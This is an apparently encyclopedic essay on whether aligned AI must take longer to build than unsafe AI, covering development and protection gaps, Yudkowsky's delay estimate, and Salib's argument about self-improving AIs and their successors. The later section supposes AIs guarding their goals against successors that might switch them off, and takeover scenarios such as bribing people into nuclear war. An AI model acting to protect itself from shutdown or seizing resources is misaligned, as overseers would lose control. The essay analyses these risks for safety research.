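# Can friendly AI take off as fast as unfriendly AI? Safety, speed and the claim that destruction is easier than construction

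## The question, its terms and what logic alone settles

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence designed to act in ways that are good for humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute coined the term, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes the design features a benevolent mind would need. Most researchers now use "aligned AI" to mean much the same thing. Unfriendly AI is any advanced AI that lacks this property, whether its makers ignored the problem, failed to solve it or never wanted to. It need not be hostile to be dangerous. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) attributes the danger to indifference, because a powerful AI may have other uses for the scarce resources that humans need to survive.

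The question is whether a developer that insists on a friendly system must take longer than a *corner-cutting project*, one that accepts any sufficiently capable system, safe or not. Many people expect the safe project always to take longer by at least some minimum amount, because destroying is easier than building, as when a house that took a year to build burns down in an hour. This argument confuses two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a safe system takes longer to build, and the second is that a system of a given ability can do harm before another can prevent it.

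The question reflects an old worry in the field. Yudkowsky and colleagues feared an arms race that would be won by whichever competitor was most willing to give up safety for speed. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* records Yudkowsky's concern that somebody would set off an unfriendly AI that improved itself very rapidly, or went "FOOM", before a friendly one was ready.

### Takeoff, serial time and the alignment tax

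Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. They prefer a slow one because during those years safety researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with, many more people would join the work, and researchers could do more of it in sequence.

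*Serial time* is calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another and that extra people or machines cannot shorten. Training a language model to follow instructions is an example. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, lists the steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: staff collect prompts and demonstrations, fine-tune the model on them, collect human comparisons of its answers, train a second model to predict those comparisons, fine-tune the first model again by reinforcement learning, and have people evaluate the result. The evaluation cannot start until the model has been trained. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the sequence took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse much of the data and code and get a fairly good model in three months. He did not expect that saving to carry over to much more capable models, because he thought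 the same techniques would at some point stop working on them.

Those months are one form of *alignment tax*, which is the performance lost, or the extra computing power, money or time needed, to make a system safe. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Yudkowsky and credits alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term. Leike divides the tax into lost performance, development expense and delayed deployment. Kokotajlo (2020) makes a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe system can compete on performance, cost and date.

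Delay is separate from other kinds of safety tax, since a system can be expensive to run and still arrive on time. If a developer must run a safe model twice and keep the better answer to match an unsafe one, Leike counts that as a tax of 100% in computing power, but development takes no longer. Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* that fewer than 1% of tasks carry catastrophic risk, and that a developer could limit the running cost by reserving expensive, very safe agents for those tasks. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and handles one task in a hundred, the total bill rises by 9%.

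The question concerns the *development gap*, the extra time a safe project needs to reach the same ability as a corner-cutting project with the same ideas and resources.

### Three readings of "destruction is easier than construction"

Applied to AI, the saying can mean that **an unsafe system is easier to build than a safe one**, which bears directly on the development gap. Both developers are building something, but the safe system has to meet more requirements. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, expects these to mean extra code, extra testing and giving up the fastest way of doing some things. He estimates the delay at 50% or more. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most tasks.)

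The saying can also mean that **a destructive goal needs less ability than a protective one**. This reading assumes the systems already exist and compares the tasks that people or the systems themselves set out to do. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI ruin* that a weak AI can be as harmless as a sponge but would not help much, because another developer could build a dangerous one some months later. He thinks that protection takes a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and that no AI weak enough to be harmless could carry one out. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* emphasizes how little ability destruction might take. An AI might need only enough skill at bribery to get people to start a nuclear war, and such an AI could exist well before one able to invent new biotechnology. This reading bears on the *protection gap*, the time between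 AI becoming able to cause a catastrophe and AI becoming able to prevent one.

Finally, the saying can mean that **an attacker needs fewer resources than a defender**, even where both have equally able AI. The amount a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack is usually called the offence–defence balance. It also affects the protection gap, but here a defender can close the gap with more money instead of waiting. If each dollar of attack takes four dollars to cancel, a defender with ten times the attacker's money is secure today. People therefore argue about the size of the ratio. In the discussion under *Six thoughts on AI safety* (2025), one participant objects that another has treated it as infinite, which would make any advantage in resources worthless, and sees no reason to believe that. Computer security provides some evidence about real ratios.

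*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal 2020) is unusual in keeping the cases apart. In its main scenario, very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI, which Bergal thinks is more likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build. In a related scenario, safe AGI comes first but cannot defend against the unsafe AGI that follows soon after, so the catastrophe still happens.

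### Why the development gap cannot be negative

Take every path by which a project could get from present ideas and resources to a system of some chosen ability, and call the whole set P. Some of these paths end in a safe system. Call that smaller set S. The safe project may use only the paths in S. The corner-cutting project may use everything in P, which includes everything in S, since it has no objection to a system that happens to be safe. The shortest path in P therefore takes no longer than the shortest path in S:

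development gap = (shortest time in S) − (shortest time in P) ≥ 0

Suppose there are only three designs. Design A takes four years and nobody can make it safe. Design B takes five years, plus another year for safety work. Design C takes five and a half years and comes out safe. A project that cuts corners on safety builds A, and a safe project builds C and finishes eighteen months later. The year of safety work on B doesn't affect this gap, because the safe project can finish sooner by building C.

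If A instead turns out to be safe, both projects build it, both finish in four years, and the gap is zero. This is logically possible, so logic alone sets no lower bound above zero, and it sets no upper bound either. *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures* considers designs that no later repair can make safe, so that a careful project has to return to a much earlier stage and try a different approach. It also allows that a safer design may not exist, in which case the safe project never finishes.

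The comparison of the house and the fire has some force as an argument about odds. There are many more ways to arrange bricks as rubble than as a house, and Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly describe the task of Friendly AI as picking out a mind that prefers to be friendly from an enormous space of possible minds. If one path in twenty is safe, and speed is unrelated to safety, then the chance that the shortest path is safe is one in twenty. Some gap is therefore likely, but it may be small. If a thousand paths all finish within a month of the shortest, about fifty of them are safe, and the gap is almost certainly under a month. For safe paths to take much longer, they must not only be rare, but the short paths must also be the unsafe ones.

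The argument also depends on the second developer being indifferent to safety. A group that *wants* a catastrophe must reject safe systems, so the paths acceptable to it no longer include the safe project's, and logic alone does not determine which will finish first.

### When the safe project finishes first

The comparison holds three things fixed, and real projects differ in all of them.

A safe project and a corner-cutting rival may differ in their goals, ideas and resources. The safe project may settle for a system that does a limited range of tasks, and it can then finish before a rival that is aiming at something much more powerful. If the safe project has made a discovery and kept it secret, no one else can take a path that depends on it. Resources include people, computing power, customers and permission to operate. A corner-cutting project that cannot hire good researchers, or that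 a regulator shuts down, does not have the same paths open to it.

The gap can also look negative if the safe project is compared with the wrong competitor. *The case for a negative alignment tax* asks whether the tax could be below zero, and disputes a wiki entry that gives "No Tax" as the best case. In Leike's example, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training, so the tax on usefulness was negative relative to those models. But a developer that cares only about money would give its model the same training, because customers want it. The safe project can at best match that developer, so the wiki entry is right that "No Tax" is the best case in a race.

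Even if both projects have the same end point, ideas and resources, the safe one can finish first, because the argument is about the best path available and each project has to search for its path. In the example above, the corner-cutting project could have finished in four years with design A. If it had first spent three years on a fourth design that failed, it would have finished in seven, well after the safe project. Careful habits may sometimes shorten the search too, if a team that inspects its system closely finds in a week a fault that delays its rival by months.

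Ignorance can also slow the safe project, and Yudkowsky thinks it does. He writes in *AGI ruin* that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the ReLU, a very simple rule for the output of an artificial neuron. It works much better than the complicated rule that most neural networks used for decades, yet the field was slow to find it. On this view, the shortest safe path may be very short, and almost as short as the shortest unsafe one, but every actual safe project takes longer because nobody knows that path. A small gap between the shortest paths therefore doesn't mean that actual safe projects will keep up, nor does it show that their delay is unavoidable.

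### The protection gap

Suppose that a single number measures ability, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and that this number doubles every *d* months. Suppose also that preventing a catastrophe takes *R* times the ability that causing one takes. After AI first becomes able to cause a catastrophe, its ability has to double log₂(*R*) times before it can prevent one, and each doubling takes *d* months:

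protection gap = *d* × log₂(*R*)

If protection needs four times as much ability as destruction does, and ability doubles every four months, the gap is two doublings, or eight months. If the two tasks are equally hard, *R* is 1 and the gap is zero. If protection is easier and *R* is one half, the gap is minus four months, which means AI could protect four months before it could destroy. The gap grows with the logarithm of *R*, so it stays modest even when *R* is large. If protection needs a thousand times as much ability, it arrives about ten doublings, or forty months, later.

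In *AGI ruin*, *R* can hardly be below 1, since Yudkowsky holds that any AI able to stop every other developer could also kill everybody. That follows from his view of protection as one enormous act. If protection can instead come from many smaller measures, such as better vaccines and more secure software, the inference fails and *R* could be above or below 1.

The single number *R* is the weakest part of the formula. *The Problem* expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first risks to whole societies will therefore probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area. An AI might design a pathogen years before any AI can run a vaccination campaign, or the reverse, and in either case no value of *R* would describe the situation well. The definition still works,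 because one can still subtract one date from the other. Protection may also need factories, laws or public trust, which would take additional months.

### How the two gaps add up

A capable but unsafe AI is no use as a guardian, since nobody can rely on it to protect anyone. What counts is when a *safe* AI reaches the protective level. Start the clock when the first AI of any kind can cause a catastrophe. A corner-cutting project reaches the protective level after *d* × log₂(*R*) months, and the safe project reaches the same level later by the development gap:

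time without protection = *d* × log₂(*R*) + development gap

With a six-month development gap added to the eight months above, the world is unprotected for fourteen months. If the safe project starts with a lead over its rivals, that lead shortens the period by the same amount.

The speed of takeoff affects the two parts differently. If ability doubles every month instead of every four, the protection gap shrinks from eight months to two. The development gap need not shrink at all if it consists of serial time, such as tests that take half a year however fast the AI improves. In those six months, a corner-cutting project's ability doubles six times and so grows 64-fold, compared with less than threefold at the slower pace. In this example, then, most of the danger in a fast takeoff comes from the time it takes to build safety, and rather little from the ease of destruction.

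The relative ease of destruction affects the sum only through *R*. If destruction is a thousand times easier than protection, the first term grows to forty months, but the development gap doesn't change, because it compares two systems of the same ability and neither has to destroy anything. The gap could be zero in that world, and it could be two years in a world where protection is as easy as attack. Showing that friendly AI must take off more slowly requires a further premise about construction, for example that safety rules out the fastest methods of building, and support for that premise has to come from engineering.

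## Yudkowsky's estimate that alignment adds at least half to development time

The Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, originally meant to build a Friendly AI itself. Its researchers thought that the first very powerful AI might decide the outcome for everyone, so they had to finish before anybody built another kind. The institute was small, and it had to make its AI friendly, a requirement its competitors did not have.

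In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (January 2013), Fox and Sotala doubted that this could work. They accepted that the institute was ahead on the theory of friendliness, but saw no reason to think it would be ahead in building systems. The few AGI designs that outsiders could examine, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems whose designers hoped to exploit several mental mechanisms that might combine in unanticipated ways. Yudkowsky, by contrast, favoured a clean hierarchy of goals. Fox and Sotala thought a team willing to use imperfect rules of thumb would have a decisive lead over any team working from pure theory, and that one such team, free of the safety constraint, would reach AGI first. They wanted practical, imperfect safety measures for the imperfect systems that people would actually build.

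According to them, the institute claimed that research on friendliness would also yield a better design for AI. This is plausible, because anyone who wants to be sure of an AI's goals has to understand how the AI works, and that understanding could help with the rest of the engineering. But the advantage would last only as long as rivals lacked the same ideas. A less careful team that obtained the better design could use it and leave the friendliness out.

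Yudkowsky replied to Fox and Sotala that "heuristic" safety, which rests on rules of thumb, had almost no chance of working. If he is right, the safe project has to wait for a theory, whereas on their view it could add imperfect measures to whichever design is fastest and lose little time. His answer therefore makes the institute's plan look harder to carry out.

### Can friendliness research run alongside the rest?

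Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had made a similar objection in 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In the essay, Yudkowsky describes realizing in late 2002 that his own early AI proposals would have ended in catastrophe. He also discusses a common excuse for neglecting safety, that a less careful rival would get there first. He suspects that researchers who use this excuse can easily imagine losing to a rival but find it much harder to imagine killing everyone by their own mistake. He may well be right about them, but a less careful rival could still get there first.

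Legg understood Yudkowsky to be proposing that researchers solve friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a group that worked in this order was unlikely to finish first. He also thought that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things.

Another participant suggested a way out. Somebody else might finish an AGI at about the time Yudkowsky finished his theory, and people could then try to combine the two. Suppose that building an AGI takes *C* years and solving friendliness takes *F* years. The delay caused by friendliness is then:

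one task after the other: delay = *F*

both tasks side by side: delay = max(0, *F* − *C*)

If *C* is ten years and *F* is twelve, which fits Legg's expectation, working in sequence adds twelve years and working in parallel adds two. If *F* is only six years, working in parallel adds no time.

A safe project saves time by using someone else's AGI only if a theory of friendliness can be added to it, and Yudkowsky thought it could not. In the discussion under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he told Legg that Friendly AI research is AGI research with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable. He added that "Do the right thing" is the AI itself and cannot be a module of it. If the finished AGI uses a design he has ruled out, the theory can't make it safe, and the safe project has to start over.

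In October 2013 one of the outsiders who met the institute's staff took a position in between, according to *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He was less convinced than the staff that developers must build safety in from the ground up. He described a sliding scale on which the more technical safety work researchers have done, the later developers can insert it. In the example with ten and twelve years, if developers have to redo a tenth of the AGI once the theory is ready, the delay is two years plus one, or three. If they have to redo all of it, the delay is two plus ten, the same twelve years as in sequence. Much of the disagreement about the development gap is therefore about how much finished work a safe project would have to redo.

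### What Yudkowsky expected in 2001 and 2006

Yudkowsky once expected the extra work to be small. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If calendar time rose in the same proportion, a ten-year project would take eleven. He concluded that ignoring friendliness would give a project no huge advantage, and that differences in funding or the researchers' intelligence would matter more. He also advised developers who deliberately slowed an AI's final ascent to keep the slowdown short compared with ordinary differences in speed between projects.

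He made an exception for a world with abundant computing power. As computers improve, he argued, building an AI takes less intelligence, but inventing a workable theory of friendliness takes as much as ever. With enough computing power, developers can use directed evolution instead of designing the AI themselves. A computer generates many programs and repeatedly selects the best. Friendliness is somewhat harder to achieve this way, and it becomes the main demand on the programmers because the computer does most of the other work. A single project that cheated on friendliness would then finish ahead of the rest. He thought humanity might get through this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

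Present AI development looks more like the exception than the rule. Most of a language model's abilities emerge from a training procedure that developers set up and run using enormous computing power, rather than from deliberate design. Training differs from evolution because it gradually adjusts one network instead of selecting among many, but in both cases the computer does work that designers would otherwise do. Yudkowsky's estimate of a tenth was for AI that people had designed, so it offers little reassurance about trained AI.

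Five years later he was more worried about incompatible methods. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes researchers who assemble working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system, and who wrongly believe that the result will be friendly. His nightmare is a field whose mature techniques together produce unfriendly AI but are useless for building friendly AI, so that researchers would have to redo three decades of work. Neural networks were among the techniques he distrusted, because their users cannot see how they reach decisions.

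If friendly AI really took three decades longer to build, it would have no chance of being built first. But Yudkowsky offered that gap as a bad case and gave no probability for it.

### The proposition and its arithmetic

In 2017 Yudkowsky estimated how much alignment would usually delay AI development. He published the estimate on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, as a proposition that readers could vote on. He was writing for people who accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, but who doubted that alignment would add much to development time.

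Yudkowsky compares two projects that have the same ideas and discoveries about AI capabilities, and similar computing resources. The first builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but taking enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The second builds an unaligned, unlimited superintelligence and takes every possible shortcut. He estimates that the aligned project would ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less.

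If the corner-cutting project takes *T* years, then:

minimum extra time = min(0.5*T*, 2 years)

| Corner-cutting project | Half of that time | Minimum extra time | Aligned project takes at least | Extra time as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 50% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years | 20% |

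So the familiar summary, that alignment adds at least half to development time, is accurate only for projects of up to four years. For longer projects, Yudkowsky's claim requires only two extra years. A delay of two and a half years on a ten-year project would add only 25%, but it would support his claim. A two-year delay could still be decisive. If AI ability doubles every four months, a rival two years ahead has had six more doublings, and its system is 64 times as capable.

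For a six-month project, the minimum added time is three months, which is less than one doubling at that rate. Three months is probably too low if the aligned project needs any test of fixed length, since a single six-month test would double the total. Yudkowsky's estimate allows for a longer delay because it gives only a minimum.

The result also depends on when *T* starts, which the proposition doesn't specify. Suppose two projects share three years of research before splitting, and the one that cuts corners finishes a year after the split. If *T* includes the shared research, it is four years, and the aligned project needs at least two more. If *T* starts at the split, it is one year, and the minimum extra time falls to six months.

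### The analogies from engineering

For his main evidence Yudkowsky takes what forecasters call the outside view. He sets aside the details of AI and asks what usually happens when engineers face demands of this kind. He names six:

- safety of any sort
- working properly in a new situation that nobody can test in advance
- holding up under strong forces
- avoiding a single catastrophic failure
- resisting strong optimization pressure that may push a system into unusual states
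- matching a user's complicated wishes in detail

As far as Yudkowsky knows, any one of these requirements normally adds at least 50% to development time. An advanced AI would have to meet several, and a project that met them without the usual delay would be extraordinarily lucky.

Yudkowsky gives examples from several fields. Engineers check a space probe with unusual care because they cannot repair it after launch. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects, at what he estimates was a hundred times the usual cost per line. The programmers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, approve each element of the code, and he guesses that this added much more than 50% to the time per function. He thinks surgeons need at least 50% longer to operate on a person than they would to perform an equally complex operation on a large plant if they were allowed to kill one plant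 in ten.

These examples make it hard to believe that strong safety requirements usually take no extra money or effort, but they are less useful for estimating a delay. The NASA figure is a cost, and an organization can spend a hundred times as much on code without taking a hundred times as long, because many reviewers can work at once. OpenBSD's programmers also kept their system smaller than the larger Linux projects. If a team spends 60% longer on each function but builds only half as many, it finishes in 80% of the time.

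The rocket comparison has a different problem. Yudkowsky says that most of the cost of a rocket goes into preventing it from exploding. But a rocket that explodes doesn't reach orbit, so even a builder with no interest in safety has to pay that cost. If an unfriendly AI were as useless to its makers, a project that cut corners would have to do the safety work too, and its speed advantage would shrink. But the worry about unfriendly AI is that it might work extremely well, in which case the project could skip that work.

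Encryption is a better analogy. An amateur's encryption program appears to work, and its weakness matters only when a capable opponent looks for it. Even professionals with mathematical proofs of security have found, years later, that one of their assumptions was false. An AI could similarly have hidden faults that appear only when something searches hard for them. But Yudkowsky contrasts the amateur's effort with that of the whole community of cryptographers, and does not say how many extra months a single careful team would need.

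All of these fields also require far more reliability than he asks of the aligned project. The careless plant surgeon in his example succeeds nine times in ten, while the careful AI project needs only a better than one-in-four chance of success. A lower standard should take less time to meet. Yudkowsky could answer that alignment is so unfamiliar that even an effort as careful as NASA's would have no more than a 25% chance of success. That may be true, but surgery and spaceflight don't provide evidence about how difficult alignment is.

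### Where the extra time goes

Yudkowsky's estimate is more persuasive when he describes what a careful team would do. It has to write extra modules for transparency and monitoring, perhaps including a separate AI, trained on different data, that inspects the main one. Where the programmers must be able to follow what the system is doing, they can't just use an enormous neural network. When somebody invents a faster method, the team has to adapt it to the safety requirements and then study it closely. The team also can't rent computers from Amazon, because it doesn't trust Amazon with the code and doesn't want its AI close to the internet.

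Some of this work need not delay development. The proposition gives both projects the same ideas and similar computing resources but does not specify their staffing, so a safe project with more programmers could have some of them write the monitoring modules while the rest build the main system. Tests and approvals are harder to do in parallel with development, since a component must exist before anyone can test it.

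The delay could be greatest where people have to approve what the AI does. In some designs Yudkowsky imagines, the system monitors every major event and a person has to approve it, so the AI can go no faster than its reviewers. If a team takes a week to write a major change and a day to approve it, the approval adds about 14% to the time. If an AI can write the same change in an hour, the day of approval makes the step 25 times as long. A percentage that is reasonable for human programmers may therefore be much too low during a fast takeoff, unless the team has an AI it trusts to do the reviewing.

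He also expects the team to forgo most self-improvement, letting the AI optimize only parts of itself that are small, relatively safe and not vital to understand fully. The programmers would have to build by hand what a corner-cutting project gets when its AI rewrites itself. Before the AI did anything important, they would question it at length about what it expected to happen, while colleagues slowed it down to inspect its internal reasoning. If something inexplicable happened, they would stop the project and find out why, whereas a corner-cutting team would keep trying patches until the system ran again.

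Not every team would choose these precautions, but Yudkowsky's estimate does not depend on them. He expects anyone with a concrete plan for alignment to have some list of measures that add work, and one important idea on that list to need 500% more work than planned. If that idea was supposed to take a tenth of the project's time, and nothing else can proceed without it, the overrun alone adds 50% to the project's length.

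### The argument from overengineering

Yudkowsky gives a more general reason for expecting a long list. Engineers can build things they do not fully understand, but the ones that work are usually much stronger than necessary. Some Roman bridges are still standing after two thousand years, which is probably longer than their builders planned for. A builder who understood the forces exactly could have used much less stone.

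The designers of the Space Shuttle did not know that the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, would be the part that failed. If they had known, they could have strengthened only the seals. A team that builds an aligned AI without a deep theory also doesn't know which part will fail, so it has to strengthen all of them.

A hypothetical system has a hundred equal parts, three of which will fail unless the team strengthens them, and strengthening a part takes half as long as building it. A team that knows which three are weak adds 1.5% to its development time, while a team that doesn't know has to strengthen all hundred and adds 50%. Most of the delay in this example comes from not knowing which parts are weak. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's remark in *AGI ruin* that a textbook from the future would make alignment quick.

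It also suggests a way to reduce the delay. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2006 that bridge-builders can choose a design they understand and add a safety margin, so they don't have to predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry a thirty-ton vehicle. A better design needs a smaller margin. Testing can also reduce the delay. If the team can find the three weak parts by letting them fail harmlessly, it doesn't need to strengthen the other ninety-seven. So the argument is strongest for faults that no safe test can find.

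The corner-cutting project understands its system no better and still needs it to work, so it will also have to do some overengineering. Only the overengineering that it can skip counts toward the difference in development time between the two projects.

### Optimism about both projects

Yudkowsky suspects that people who expect a small delay are being too optimistic, as people usually are about schedules. He recalls an experiment in which students gave nearly identical forecasts for the best case and the average case, and the actual outcomes were slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts. He also mentions the story that computer vision was once assigned to two undergraduates as a summer project. He argues that people tend to underestimate AI problems and that alignment is another such problem.

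This is good advice for anyone planning an alignment project, but it also applies to the rival, since computer vision was a capability problem. If people underestimate both kinds of work by half, both projects take twice as long as planned and the percentage difference between them stays the same. The percentage rises only if people underestimate alignment by more than they underestimate the rest of the project.

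Yudkowsky thinks alignment adds at least half to development time because a sufficiently general AI might solve problems such as vision without extra work from its developers, but would not acquire good goals just by being intelligent. He thinks it would not even learn to identify concepts that involve human values just by learning about the natural world. Language models are evidence against that second claim, since they learn what people mean by cruelty or fairness from the same text they learn geography from. Whether they reliably act on these concepts is a separate question, so he could still be right about the extra work.

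Yudkowsky then asks the reader to imagine a project manager whose client wants a critical, very reliable feature that affects every part of a program. He expects that the manager could not deliver it in only 10% more time than a version without the feature, built by cutting every corner. He treats 50% as a modest threshold that almost any experienced manager would expect alignment to exceed. Yet in 2001 he had predicted an increase close to 10% for friendliness, if programmer-hours are any guide to calendar time. He does not explain the change on the Arbital page, and neither figure comes from measured AI projects.

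### An estimate with two different end points

Yudkowsky's proposition is explicitly about the "default", "ordinary" or "modal" case, so it allows exceptions. If alignment added 60% to development time in seven out of ten possible developments and nothing in the other three, the proposition would be true and the lower bound on the gap would still be zero. His estimate of what usually happens therefore doesn't conflict with the argument from shared paths, which rules out only a negative gap.

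Another difficulty is that the two projects build different things. The corner-cutting project finishes when it has an unlimited superintelligence, while the safe project can stop at an aligned advanced AI, which Yudkowsky elsewhere on the page describes as a "Task AGI" or a "partially superhuman" intelligence. The development gap, however, compares systems of equal ability.

Let *L* be the time that the corner-cutting project needs to match the ability of the aligned AI, and *T* the time it needs to reach unlimited superintelligence. Then the proposition implies:

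development gap ≥ min(0.5*T*, 2 years) + (*T* − *L*)

Suppose that *L* is three years and *T* is four. The proposition then implies that the aligned project takes at least six years, which is at least twice as long as an unaligned system of equal ability takes. But the analogies support an increase of about 50% for the same kind of product. Applied to the three-year system, that increase gives an aligned AI after four and a half years. That is six months after the rival's superintelligence, whereas the proposition requires a delay of at least two years.

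This matters little if takeoff is fast, because *L* and *T* are almost equal when an AI goes from somewhat superhuman to unlimited in a few weeks. If takeoff is slow, they may be years apart, and the evidence for a 50% delay at equal ability no longer supports the proposition as written. Someone could then accept all of Yudkowsky's analogies and still vote against it.

### Whether careful work saves time

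Software engineers often argue that a careful project can finish before a careless one. A programmer can correct a fault in minutes on the day she makes it, but the same fault may take weeks to repair after other people have built on it. By this argument, 50% is much too high an estimate of the added time. The cases on the Arbital page suggest that care does add time. Both views can be right, because the first tests usually catch many common faults, which can save time overall, while later tests can add time by searching for a few rare ones.

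Suppose a first round of testing takes ten weeks and saves fifteen weeks of repairs. A second round also takes ten weeks but saves only four, and a third takes ten and saves one. A developer interested only in speed stops after the first round, while a safe project does all three and finishes fifteen weeks later. The first round saves both projects a net five weeks compared with no testing, so it doesn't help the safe project catch up.

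Quality work that speeds up delivery, like training a model to follow instructions, gives the safe project no advantage over a sensible rival, because the rival would do it too. Yudkowsky describes a project "cutting all possible corners", which taken literally includes skipping the first ten weeks of tests. But that project would be a weaker competitor than the sensible rival, which is the one that matters in a race.

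Yudkowsky would probably answer that ordinary software is the wrong comparison, because most developers can release a program, see it fail and repair it. He is concerned with software that has to work the first time it runs in conditions nobody could fully test beforehand. He writes that the required property might be easy in theory and still take 50% longer to get right in practice.

How far this applies depends on when the dangerous faults appear. If they appear in systems too weak to do much damage, developers can find and correct them between releases, as they do with other software, and some of the extra testing will save as much time as it takes. If they appear only when a system is too powerful to correct, experience with earlier systems helps less, and the space probe is a better analogy. Developers now have many general-purpose AIs to practise on, whereas in 2017 they had none, but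 repairing faults in these systems doesn't show that developers could correct faults that appear only in more powerful ones.

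## A self-improving AI that must control its own successors

Yudkowsky assumes that people run the project when he lists precautions such as having them approve each major change. In a takeoff, AI does most of the research, and each system helps build a more capable one. Whether safety slows this process depends partly on whether an unfriendly AI would also need precautions.

In 2021, Yudkowsky thought that the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely have turned himself into a superintelligence if he had been able to read his own source code and try out altered versions of himself, though he might have been more cautious for fear of damaging his own goals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, replied that an AI taking off probably has to deal with its own version of the alignment problem. An AI with goals has a reason to care whether its successor shares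 them, because a more capable successor with different goals could take its resources or switch it off.

### Why an unfriendly AI has an alignment problem

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips is considering whether to build a better AI. If it tells the new AI to collect steel, the new AI may take apart the old one's hardware for the metal.

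The old AI could instead copy its objective function, the formula that scores its performance in training. But if that formula gives each AI credit only for its own paper clips, the two will compete for the same resources. Even if they shared a formula that gave both credit for every paper clip, their goals might differ, because an AI can learn to value something that accompanied a high score in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

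Salib cites an experiment in which developers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. In an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. In the same way, the old paper-clip AI might have come to value bending metal, while the new one might find casting faster and come to value that instead. The new AI would make more paper clips but fail by the old one's standards.

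The old AI can read and copy its formula, but its actual goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as it is for people. The danger remains if the AI retrains itself instead of building a separate system. As Salib points out, an AI whose goals had changed during retraining would want to keep the new ones.

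If he is right, an unfriendly AI has to do some of the same safety work as a friendly one. Suppose each needs ten months to build a successor and four to make sure it has the right goals, and people then need two more to confirm that the friendly AI's successor is safe. The unfriendly AI takes fourteen months and the friendly one sixteen, so the friendly AI is only two months slower even though it spends six months on safety work.

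### How an unfriendly AI could avoid the cost

The more common view is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since more intelligence helps with almost any goal (If Anyone Builds It, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*). An AI might also pass on its goals to its successors more easily than people can instil theirs in an AI, because people cannot write down everything they care about, while an AI might have a simple goal that is easy to check. It could also run more copies of itself, or run on faster chips, without any new training. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might also be easier for an AI made of separate parts that it could test one at a time.

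Salib replies that copies can still compete if each wants to make the paper clips itself, and that large groups, such as companies and governments, often act in ways their members did not intend. He accepts that faster hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, and people could notice. These obstacles seem smaller than the difficulty of training a new system with the right goals. However, a friendly AI could use the same shortcuts. Once people have built one, it can copy itself as easily as an unfriendly AI can.

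Some AIs may not care what succeeds them. Salib's argument applies to systems that understand their own goals and act on them. He excludes tools that people use to improve AI but that lack this understanding, though he considers them a serious danger. A language model might write the training code for its replacement because its developers asked. If another model refused, a project willing to cut corners could switch to one that didn't. An AI's interest in its own survival therefore slows the project only if the AI has some control over the pace.

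An AI might also understand the danger and go ahead anyway. Salib expects AIs to recognize the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can align a successor. His evidence is that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability until someone solves alignment, at least if the decision is up to the AIs. But he also observes that people understand the risk and keep building more capable AI, partly because they expect their rivals to. He suggests that AIs might cooperate better because there would be few of them and they might be able to read one another's code. However, an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has little to gain from waiting.

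Carelessness has different consequences for the two kinds of AI. If each new system has a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the original goals have about a 53% chance of surviving six handovers. A friendly project would then have almost an even chance of losing everything it worked for. An unfriendly AI might lose its goals too, but its replacement would probably also be unfriendly, so humans would be no safer. The comparison of the house and the fire is apt in this respect, because only a friendly takeoff needs every handover to go right.

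### Six generations with and without checks

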